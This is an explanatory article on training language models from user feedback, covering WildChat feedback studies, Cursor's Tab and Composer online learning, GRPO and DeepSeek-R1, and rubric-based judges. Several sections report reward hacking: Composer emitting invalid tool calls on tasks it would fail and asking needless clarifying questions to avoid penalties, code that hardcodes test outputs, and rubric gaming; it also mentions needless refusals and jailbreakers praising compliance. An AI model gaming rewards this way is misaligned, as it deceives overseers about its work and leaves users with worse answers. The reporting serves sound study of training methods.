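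Meta also used prompts to make lasting changes to Llama 2. It put an instruction to be safe and responsible before prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, collected the improved answers, and trained the model to give them without the instruction. The same method led to vague answers and needless refusals when applied to harmless requests, so Meta used it only on the provocative prompts and kept a new answer only when the safety reward model scored it above the original.

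## Other signals from use: follow-up messages and accepted edits

A developer that learned from users' ordinary behavior could avoid the wait for labelers and the shortage of ratings. After reading an answer, people ask again, point out mistakes, and keep or delete what the model wrote. Researchers have tried to learn from chatbot users' follow-up messages. Makers of coding tools have trained models on what programmers do with suggested code, and one has updated its models every few hours.

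### What users write next

Suppose a chatbot tells someone to boil an egg "until it is done". In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sort the user's possible reactions into types that Shachar Don-Yehiya and colleagues proposed a year earlier. The examples here are invented.

| Type of feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "How many minutes does a soft-boiled egg take?" |
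| Pointing out an error | "That doesn't answer my question." |
| Correcting the error | "No, give me a time in minutes." |
| Asking for more | "How can I tell when it's done?" |
| Praise | "Perfect, thanks!" |

Unlike a thumbs-down, a correction includes what the user wanted instead. But most conversations also contain messages that start a new topic, so the developer has to find the feedback first. Researchers usually give a language model the conversation and a description of each message type, and ask it to label every follow-up message.

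A model's labels for user feedback can be inaccurate. Liu and colleagues labeled 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model correctly classified 55 percent of the messages as praise, complaint or neither, and identified only 36 percent of the messages that the researchers had marked as feedback.

Studies also disagree about how common feedback is. Three of them examined WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. These studies are by Liu and colleagues; Jin, Xu and colleagues (*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, 2025); and Peng, Qi and colleagues (*WILDREWARD*, 2026).

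| Study | Who labeled the messages | Follow-ups containing feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The researchers, for 34 conversations | 92% |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4o | 45% |
| Peng and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, for 10,000 messages | 18% |

Much of the gap comes from differences in how the studies defined feedback. Liu and colleagues counted requests for missing information, and nearly half of the messages in their small sample came from the fifth turn or later. Peng and colleagues counted only explicit approval or disapproval. Jin and colleagues' figure includes users who merely repeated a request.

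Feedback becomes more common as a conversation goes on. Liu and colleagues found it in 85 of the 86 WildChat messages from the fifth turn onward, and Jin and colleagues classified 83 percent of messages after the fifth turn as renewed attempts with feedback. Many conversations probably last that long because the user still doesn't have what they asked for. Praise is rare throughout, at 1 to 2 percent of follow-ups in the two automated counts, but still more common than love reactions at Meta AI.

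### Praise for answers the model should have refused

Liu and colleagues also studied LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. They took 1,000 prompts whose answers had drawn praise, 1,000 whose answers had drawn complaints and 1,000 at random. The prompts that led to praise were the lowest in quality and slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read the praised prompts and found that many came from people trying to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to do something its developer had forbidden. These users praised the model when it complied, to encourage it to continue.

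In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were the best written of the three groups, perhaps because users were pleased when the model handled a difficult, specific request. Training a model on users' thanks can therefore reward good work in one product and a safety failure in another.

Complaints were less suspect than praise. Refusals made up less than 3 percent of the models' answers in every group and were about as common before complaints as before praise. Most complaints were therefore about bad answers rather than refusals, so Liu and colleagues used complaints for their main training experiment.

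### Training on the content of a complaint

The experiment tested whether a model learns more from what a complaint says than from the fact that someone complained. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts from the logs, giving it either the prompt alone or the prompt with the old answer and the user's complaint. They then fine-tuned two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of the new answers. For comparison, they trained the same models with KTO, using praise as the "desirable" label and complaints as the "undesirable" label.

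GPT-4 graded the results on two sets of questions. MT-Bench has 80 short, two-part questions written by people for testing. WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. The table shows the scores for training on WildChat.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
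| Praise and complaints, with KTO | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same prompts, with the complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint produced the best scores on the short questions, but the worst scores of the three sets of new answers on the complex ones. With LMSYS conversations, showing the complaint helped Vicuna but not Mistral on the short questions, and again hurt both models on the complex ones.

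The way the training examples are built may explain this. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg, gets an answer, and then asks about duck eggs. The improved answer covers duck eggs too. The model is trained on only the first question paired with the improved answer, so it learns to add things the user hasn't mentioned. That can help with a short, vague question. But in WildBench requests, users already spell out what they want, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess what users haven't said follows such instructions less closely.

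A separate comparison on LMSYS supports this explanation. A reward model compared answers written with access to the complaint against answers written without it. The answers written with access to the complaint won 48 percent of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, but 19 percent of the time when it was given only the original question.

### Meta's training on user conversations

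Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, reported better results a few months later. They started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and had it answer the user messages in WildChat. Where the user had tried again with feedback, the model used that feedback to revise its answer. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer the revision to the original.

In a second method, the model wrote 64 answers to a prompt, and an existing reward model picked the best and worst as a training pair. The reward model's input also included a "persona", a summary of the user's preferences drawn from their earlier conversations. This method doesn't need the user to complain about an answer, so it can use requests that got no follow-up.

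The team tested both methods on later conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model judged whether each user would prefer the new answer to the one ChatGPT had given. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are standard tests that aren't tailored to any particular user.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Test on WildChat users | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
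| Revisions made without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Revisions made with the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Reward model without persona | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Reward model with persona | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

Revising answers with feedback raised the score on WildChat users by 19.5 points, but revising them without feedback raised it by 13.8. On the standard tests, feedback added about one point or less. Ten people each judged 50 answers and preferred the trained models to the original Llama nearly three-quarters of the time, but this comparison doesn't separate the value of the feedback from that of a second attempt.

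The gains also depended on discarding bad data. When the team trained on every revision, the score on WildChat users rose by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 after filtering. The filter removed any revision that the reward model scored below the original, along with low-quality prompts. Conventional reward models learn from labelers' comparisons, so the method still relied on the kind of data it was meant to replace.

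The same amount of feedback was more useful when it came from more people. Training on conversations from 1,268 users worked better than training on an equally large set from 10 users.

In one reasoning experiment, simulated users told the model which step of a mathematical solution was wrong, but not how to fix it. The model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. The simulated users' complaints came from human experts' step-by-step corrections, so they were always well informed, whereas real users often can't tell which step is wrong.

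### A reward model made from follow-up messages

Peng and colleagues used follow-up messages only to grade the answers that came before them. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, discard unclear cases and sort the remaining messages into four categories: explicit rejection, correction of an error, engaged follow-up and explicit satisfaction. This left 186,000 answers, each with a grade $y$ from 1 to 4.

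Their reward model, WildReward, estimates the probability that an answer's grade exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and adds these up:

$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1 \mid x) + P(y>2 \mid x) + P(y>3 \mid x)$$

If the three probabilities are 95, 60 and 10 percent, the score is 2.65, the average grade the model predicts. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this number has a fixed meaning and doesn't require two answers to the same prompt. Peng and colleagues report that it distinguishes liked from disliked answers across different conversations better than conventional reward models do. But as in any comparison across topics, a model can do well on this test by learning which requests tend to satisfy people.

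Tests that compare two answers to the same prompt are more convincing. The larger version of WildReward was the most accurate of the ten models compared on two tests that prioritize factual correctness over style. It was only average at predicting which answers people prefer, and near the bottom on RewardBench, an older general test. Peng and colleagues think it learned about correctness because users complain about long answers that are wrong. The results on correctness may also be partly due to WildReward's underlying model, Qwen3, which is newer than the models behind its rivals.

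Users sometimes objected when the chat model had rightly refused a request, and correcting the labels in these cases changed how the reward model treated refusals in general. The researchers found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3 percent of the data. With the corrections, the smaller version of WildReward scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer 90.4 percent of the time, up from 28.5 percent. But it scored a helpful answer above a needless refusal only 72 percent of the time, down from 97 percent.

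The team then used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 prompts. The average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6 when the model kept generating new answers during training, but only to 58.6 when all the answers came from the original model. A reward model can score those new answers, which isn't possible with only a record of past user complaints.

### Why the results differ

The first two studies both compared answers revised with a user's feedback to answers written without it, and their results on this comparison are closer than their conclusions suggest. Liu and colleagues found that the feedback helped on some general tests and hurt on others, while Jin and colleagues found almost no difference. The clear benefit in Meta's study appeared on conversations with the same sort of users who had supplied the feedback.

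The studies also treated bad data differently. Liu and colleagues labeled feedback with a model that missed most of it, then trained their models to imitate the revised answers without checking that each was an improvement. Meta's models learned from the contrast between a revision and the original. Jin and colleagues tried both approaches on their own data and found that imitation worked less well.

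WildReward avoids the duck-egg problem because it learns to grade the answer the user saw, rather than to produce what the user asked for later.

None of the three teams released a trained model to users and collected new conversations from it. Their results show that old logs contain useful information, but they don't show what would happen if a company repeated the process on a live product, where the model could learn to get users to thank it or to avoid complaints.

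### Using the model's own reaction to a complaint

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from follow-ups without labels, rewritten answers or a reward model. Chat models can usually improve an answer once they read the user's complaint. The researchers therefore compare the probability the model gives each token of its answer before it sees the user's next message, $p_{\text{before}}$, with the probability it gives the same token afterward, $p_{\text{after}}$:

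$$A_i = \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(i)}{p_{\text{before}}(i)}$$

Here $i$ is the token's position in the answer. Suppose a model begins a work email with "Hey", and the user asks for something more formal. If the model gave "Hey" a probability of 30 percent without seeing that request and would have given it 3 percent after seeing it, $A_i$ is $\log 0.1$, or −2.3, and training makes that opening less likely. If the user instead asks for the capital of Peru, the probability barely changes, so training barely changes the model.

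The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained feedback. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent, and the model improved slightly on four other measures. With randomly chosen conversations, the win rate rose only to 50.7 percent, and performance on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly. Older OpenAI models had written the answers in these logs, so the data was also off-policy.

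Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a fair complaint from an attempt at manipulation. A user who objects to every refusal would push the model toward compliance. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) used simulated users' replies to judge an AI agent's individual steps, and also checked whether the agent completed the task. Using the replies raised average performance, but most of the gain came from telephone-support tasks, where users said more about what had gone wrong. Performance fell in some other areas.

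### Accepting or ignoring a code suggestion

Programmers who use an AI code editor give feedback without having to write any comments. In the editor Cursor, the Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit as they type. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion or ignores it and keeps working. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trained the model directly on these choices. Cursor released the new model in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

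Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, but it shouldn't show a suggestion every time, because bad suggestions interrupt people. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing a suggestion gives the model a higher average reward than showing nothing if the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The average reward is 0.15 at a 40 percent chance and −0.15 at a 10 percent chance. Rewards of 0.6 for an accepted suggestion and −0.4 for a rejected one would raise the threshold to 40 percent. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the size of a suggestion and the option to jump elsewhere in the code.

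A 25 percent threshold is demanding. When GitHub made its Copilot assistant generally available, programmers accepted about 26 percent of its suggestions on average, according to ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness*, so many individual suggestions must have had less than a 25 percent chance of being accepted. At the time, Copilot used a separate small model to hide unpromising suggestions, whereas Cursor trained the main model to withhold them.

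This kind of training needs on-policy data, so after each update Cursor has to give the new model to users and record which suggestions they accept. In 2025, releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests in that time. The same number of Meta AI messages would receive only about 25,000 to 33,000 love reactions.

### What a higher acceptance rate means

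The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). If programmers accepted 26 percent of the old model's suggestions, the number they rejected fell by about 29 percent. On these figures, programmers benefited by being interrupted less often.

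Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, about a competing editor, points out that a company can raise its acceptance rate by showing only the most obvious suggestions. Cognition kept the frequency of suggestions constant and tried to make each one more useful, and reports 54 percent more characters per prediction. GitHub's *The road to better completions* warns that optimizing for acceptance can favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters remain in the code.

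GitHub made similar gains without a fast loop. It trained a model to suggest a programmer's next edit, and a large reasoning model graded the suggestions during training. GitHub used programmers' acceptances only to test new versions. The last column below is the product of the changes in the two columns before it.

| Release, all in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions in total |
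|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

GitHub's November release changed both rates by about as much as Cursor's did. The companies started from different models, so the table can't show which method is better. But GitHub tested nearly 30 candidates over the summer without finding one good enough to replace the May version. A working two-hour loop might have avoided that delay.

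Augment Code, another maker of coding tools, had trained on programmers' behavior by November 2024, before Cursor did. *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024) describes how the company trained a reward model on edits by its staff and by users who had opted in. Dong compares the benefit to doubling the model's size. In Augment Code's later ranking of improvements to its model, this training added 1.3 percent, slightly less than a better base model and half as much as showing the model the programmer's recent edits.

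There is little independent evidence. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* reports an attempt to reproduce Cursor's method with a small open model, whose score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10. RLinf had too few real users, so it used another AI model to judge the suggestions in both training and testing. The experiment shows that the method works when it has a steady reward, but not that programmers' choices provide a good one.

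### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, such as finding a bug, changing several files and running tests. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs automatic tests and releases the new version if it finds no serious decline. Daily Dose of Data Science, which dates the announcement to March 2026, cites keeping an edit and sending a dissatisfied follow-up message as examples of these reactions.

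In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code after this training, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The model also responded 10.3 percent faster. These gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't give the number of users or the margins of error.

The model also learned two ways to avoid penalties. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model wrote an invalid tool call. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Training penalized its failed attempts at these tasks but not the invalid calls, so the share of invalid calls could grow. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

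Composer's other loophole was to ask the user to clarify a risky task instead of editing anything. Part of the reward depended on the code it wrote, so it could avoid a penalty this way. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged further ones, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop while monitoring the model and changed the reward. Meta's classifiers had the opposite fault and undervalued clarifying questions because users seldom reacted to them.

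Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in a live product, because users with real work to do will object. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which leave the task undone, but less so for faults that users don't notice. A programmer may keep code with a security flaw for months, and training would reward that edit as a success.

Most of Composer's ability came from sources other than live user feedback. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor built that version from an open model, Kimi K2.5. The company trained it further on code and then used large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated copies of the Cursor environment. Outside tests of Composer 2.5, such as those in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, found it fast and inexpensive compared with leading rivals. These tests measured the finished product, so they can't show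 how much the live feedback contributed.

### Why chat is harder

Programmers accept code suggestions as part of their work. Nearly every suggestion gets a response within seconds, and the response is only about that suggestion. RLinf's system counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Composer's users typically react within an hour. They can also run the code, so their decision to keep it reflects more than whether it reads well.

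Ordinary chat has plenty of messages but few such actions. Someone who asks how to word a letter may copy the answer into another program, where the chatbot's developer can't see whether they send it, rewrite it or delete it. Their next message may be about something else, and if they don't write back, they may be satisfied or fed up.

Tab can also show nothing when it predicts that the programmer would reject a suggestion, and the programmer loses little. A chatbot, however, has to respond. If it learned to avoid every answer that users would probably reject, it would avoid giving unwelcome news and refusing requests even when it should.

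Fast deployment is the only advantage that chat companies could copy, since they too can replace a model within a day or so. But they don't have an equally quick way to establish that the new version is safe. Cursor can run a set of programming tests before each release. A general chatbot also gives medical, legal and personal advice, and people may not notice its mistakes within five hours.

Coding may lose some of its advantage as a source of feedback. Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours. Each reaction should then be more informative, because it would concern a complete piece of work. But there would be fewer reactions, and it would be harder to tell from each one which of the agent's many steps had caused the result.

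## What automatically checked rewards changed

In some subjects, a developer can judge a model's answers without users or labelers. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run the model's code on test cases. Developers train reasoning models largely on such verifiable rewards. The model tries each problem many times, a program checks every attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

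### Scoring a group of attempts

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, compares each answer's reward with an estimate of the expected reward. A second neural network, usually about as large as the policy, supplies that estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which saves memory and computation by removing this second network. GRPO has the policy answer the same question several times and uses the group's average reward as the estimate.

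*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on the reasoning model of that name, gives the advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary.

Suppose a model tries a geometry problem eight times. Two attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.43, or −0.58. Training makes every token of the two correct attempts more likely and every token of the other six less likely. The table shows how the advantages change with the number of correct attempts.

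| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. If all eight attempts at a problem succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from it. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a variant of GRPO that discards such groups of attempts.

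The method therefore works only if the model can already solve a problem sometimes. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has about an 8 percent chance of at least one success in a group of eight attempts, and 15 percent in a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used. DeepSeek thinks its base model could produce plausible solutions because its pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code.

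### Why checks are faster than ratings

All the attempts in a group answer the same question, so an answer can't look good just because its question was easy, whereas users' ratings can be higher just because the topic was easy. The check also covers every attempt, while users of Meta AI sent a heart for about one message in 1,000. And an answer key stays correct when the model changes.

Automatic checks made the feedback loop much faster. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million checked answers. This took 198 hours, or about eight days, on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. Meta needed 14 weeks to collect 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. DeepSeek's hourly rate was about 45 times as high, although a comparison and a pass-or-fail check provide different information.

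The data also stayed nearly on-policy. R1-Zero generated 8,192 answers at a time, and DeepSeek used them for 16 small updates before generating more. By the totals above, each cycle took about 18 minutes on average, compared with 1.5 to 2 hours for Cursor's fastest cycle.

Automatic checks also let a policy move further from its starting point, because strange reasoning doesn't make a correct final answer wrong. The KL penalty therefore matters less. DeepSeek kept a small penalty but replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, and *Reasoning Curriculum* dropped the penalty to encourage exploration.

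Some automatic checks are slow, however. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because evaluating each attempt took too long, and it reports no large improvement on those tasks over its earlier chat model.

People also still have to supply the problems and a way to check the answers. DeepSeek drew its 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions. For thousands of programming-contest problems whose tests weren't public, it had a model write programs that generated test cases. It then used human contestants' correct solutions to discard faulty tests and their incorrect solutions to find tests that exposed errors. This work takes time, but the developer can reuse the problems and tests with every later model.

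### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released the first public reasoning model, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that the full o1 model solved 74 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, while GPT-4o solved 12 percent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1's reasoning, but the announcement doesn't explain how the company rewarded the answers, so R1 is the better documented case.

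DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, without any demonstrations. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs, and because retraining them would have taken more computing power.

R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew much longer, and as it increasingly checked its own work, words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions.

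To make R1 a usable product, DeepSeek added several stages. It collected correct solutions from R1-Zero, and annotators rewrote some of them in a natural style. A model rewrote others in the same style, and people checked the results. The table shows the scores after each stage. The Codeforces rating measures skill in programming contests, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model.

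| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with checks | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with checks, plus a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
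| R1 | Reinforcement learning with checks, then with preference rewards too | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is the clearest test of what automatic checks contribute. The AIME score rose by 15 points and AlpacaEval 2 by less than 6, while the score on Arena-Hard, another test of general helpfulness, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude in the *Nature* version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that training on reasoning had a limited effect on tests of user preference. Similarly, OpenAI's human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

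### What still needed preferences

Much of what people want from a chatbot has no correct answer for a program to check against. For example, a program can't verify whether a reply to someone who has lost a job is kind enough, or whether a person should open a café. Even in mathematics, DeepSeek left out proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

DeepSeek therefore brought back reward models in the final stage of training. One, trained on 66,000 comparisons, scored helpfulness. The other, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe, scored safety. DeepSeek used these models to reward answers to general requests and still used automatic checks for reasoning problems.

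The team used DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model, to compare answers for helpfulness. They ran each comparison four times, shuffling the order of the answers, and kept only pairs with a clear winner. To avoid a bias toward long answers, they also made sure that winning and losing answers were similar in length overall. The questions came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share them. As with InstructGPT, users did not judge the answers.

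Scores rose in this stage by 25 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 17 points on Arena-Hard. Some of that gain may reflect the choice of judge. DeepSeek-V3 made the comparisons used to train the reward model by following Arena-Hard's judging instructions, so the reward model learned the same standard later used to score Arena-Hard.

DeepSeek could train for 10,400 steps with automatically checked rewards, but it used preference rewards for only the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage, because longer training led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. The same over-optimization had limited RLHF before reasoning models.

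Verifiable rewards greatly improved models in subjects where answers can be checked without asking users, but they didn't solve the problem of learning from users. Developers still needed someone's judgment for tone, taste and advice, and thumbs-up clicks were no more informative than before.

### Model judges with written rubrics

Developers have tried to extend checks to such tasks by writing down what a good answer should contain. A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, and a language model judges whether the answer meets each of them. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, defines the reward as a weighted average:

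$$R_{\text{rubric}}(y) = \frac{\sum_r w_r\, s_r(y)}{\sum_r w_r}$$

Here $s_r(y)$ is the judge's score for report $y$ on criterion $r$, and $w_r$ is the criterion's weight. The researchers add smaller rewards for format, citations and use of the search tool.

Like an answer key, a rubric applies to every answer as soon as the model writes it. It also makes the standard explicit, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons gives only a number. But someone still has to choose the standard. A rubric for the café question might reward encouragement, a list of risks or both, and the model will learn to give whichever the rubric rewards.

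Often another model writes the rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads the question and a reference answer, then writes criteria in four categories: essential, important, optional and pitfalls to avoid. The rubric therefore depends on who wrote the reference answer and on the instructions for turning it into criteria. Under those instructions, for example, brevity is an optional criterion.

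Human comparisons can also shape rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that learns to write rubrics. The model receives a reward when its rubric ranks a report that people preferred above one they rejected. Earlier, the same comparisons might have been used to train an ordinary reward model.

### How models exploit checks

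A model can pass a check without doing the task. If it has access to the test cases for a program, it can write code that returns the expected output for those inputs and fails on all others. Hidden tests, which DeepSeek used for contest problems, make this harder. OpenAI noted some reward hacking in its tests of o1.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) documents a rubric for medical answers that could give as much credit for a reminder to stay hydrated as for a correct triage decision, a judgment of how urgently the patient needs care. Almost any model can produce the reminder, but triage requires clinical reasoning that the model doesn't reliably have.

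Suppose such a rubric has four equally weighted criteria, and the model makes the right triage decision in 40 percent of its answers and mentions hydration in 20 percent. If it learns to mention hydration every time, its average reward rises by 0.20. If it improves its triage from 40 to 60 percent, which is much harder, its average reward rises by only 0.05. Giving triage five times the weight of each other criterion would raise the gain from triage to 0.125 and cut the gain from hydration to 0.10, but someone has to choose that weight.

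To test whether the reward had this flaw, the researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to imitate what trained models did. Paraphrasing an answer changed its score by only about one point, so the judge was fairly consistent. Naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the score considerably, while naming only the general topic added nothing. A trained model could therefore earn a high score by mentioning many specific items without explaining any of them.

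The judge can also be too lenient. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes judges that gave full credit to answers that met only one part of a two-part criterion or covered fewer items than the rubric required.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that training is robust to erroneous rewards. This is plausible if the errors are random. If a checker reverses 10 percent of its verdicts at random, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1, so training still favors correct answers. But in the hydration case the error always favors the same behavior, so more training strengthens that behavior.

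### How developers combine rewards now

DeepSeek's account of R1 is the most complete recipe from the leading developers discussed here, and it reports no use of users' ratings.

OpenAI has disclosed some of the signals it uses in its rewards, such as correctness and user approval, but not how it weights them. It is unknown whether OpenAI still rewards models for thumbs-up ratings, as it did in the withdrawn GPT-4o update. Cursor is the clearest current example of a company that trains on user reactions.

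Some evidence about the mix of rewards used in 2026 comes from research papers that cite developers' technical reports. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites reports by DeepSeek and Xiaomi, among others, as signs that rubrics, model-written judgments and rewards computed by code all matter in large-scale training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* cites Microsoft's AI team and Xiaomi when it lists style, consistency and length as qualities a developer might reward besides correctness. These citations suggest that mixed rewards are common, but they don't show how much each kind contributes.

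Human comparisons probably make up a smaller share of the feedback used in training than they did in 2022, since automatic checks and model judges can each score millions of answers. But human judgment may have more influence than the number of labeled comparisons would indicate. It can enter through the reward model, the rubric, the reference answer or the instructions to the judge, and counting comparisons would miss most of these.

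### Whether releases became more frequent

Companies now release named models much more often. OpenAI and Anthropic together went from one major model every 73 days in 2023 to one every 18 days in 2026, according to a chart from X quoted in a Chinese trade-press article, 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). The outlet's own count is similar, with eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between January 1 and September 22, 2026, or one every 33 days and one every 44 days, respectively.

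These figures probably overstate how much faster any one model improves, because many of the new releases are cheaper or smaller versions. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) describes a run of such models from the two companies in late September, with price among the main selling points. They included OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later.

Within a single product line, the change looks smaller. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22, 57 and 60 days apart. OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o had come about 70 days apart, but they kept the same name, so a count of named models would exclude them. This comparison covers only two companies and a few releases, but it suggests that new names and additional versions account for much of the apparent acceleration.

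### What might explain the faster pace

Verifiable rewards may have helped by removing the wait for labelers from part of the training. But collecting comparisons took only 7 of the 26 days in the earlier estimate for a developer with a standing team, and a new model still has to go through safety tests and a rollout. No developer has published a schedule showing how much time automatic checks saved.

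新智元 attributes faster releases to AI that helps build its successors. It cites Anthropic's report that Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. At OpenAI, AI agents were working 3.1 times as many eight-hour workdays as human researchers by mid-August. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second.

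The timing fits, but time worked is a poor measure of useful results, and the interval is based on only a few releases. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, writes that coding agents became reliable enough for daily use with the models of November 2025. Any acceleration before then would need another explanation.

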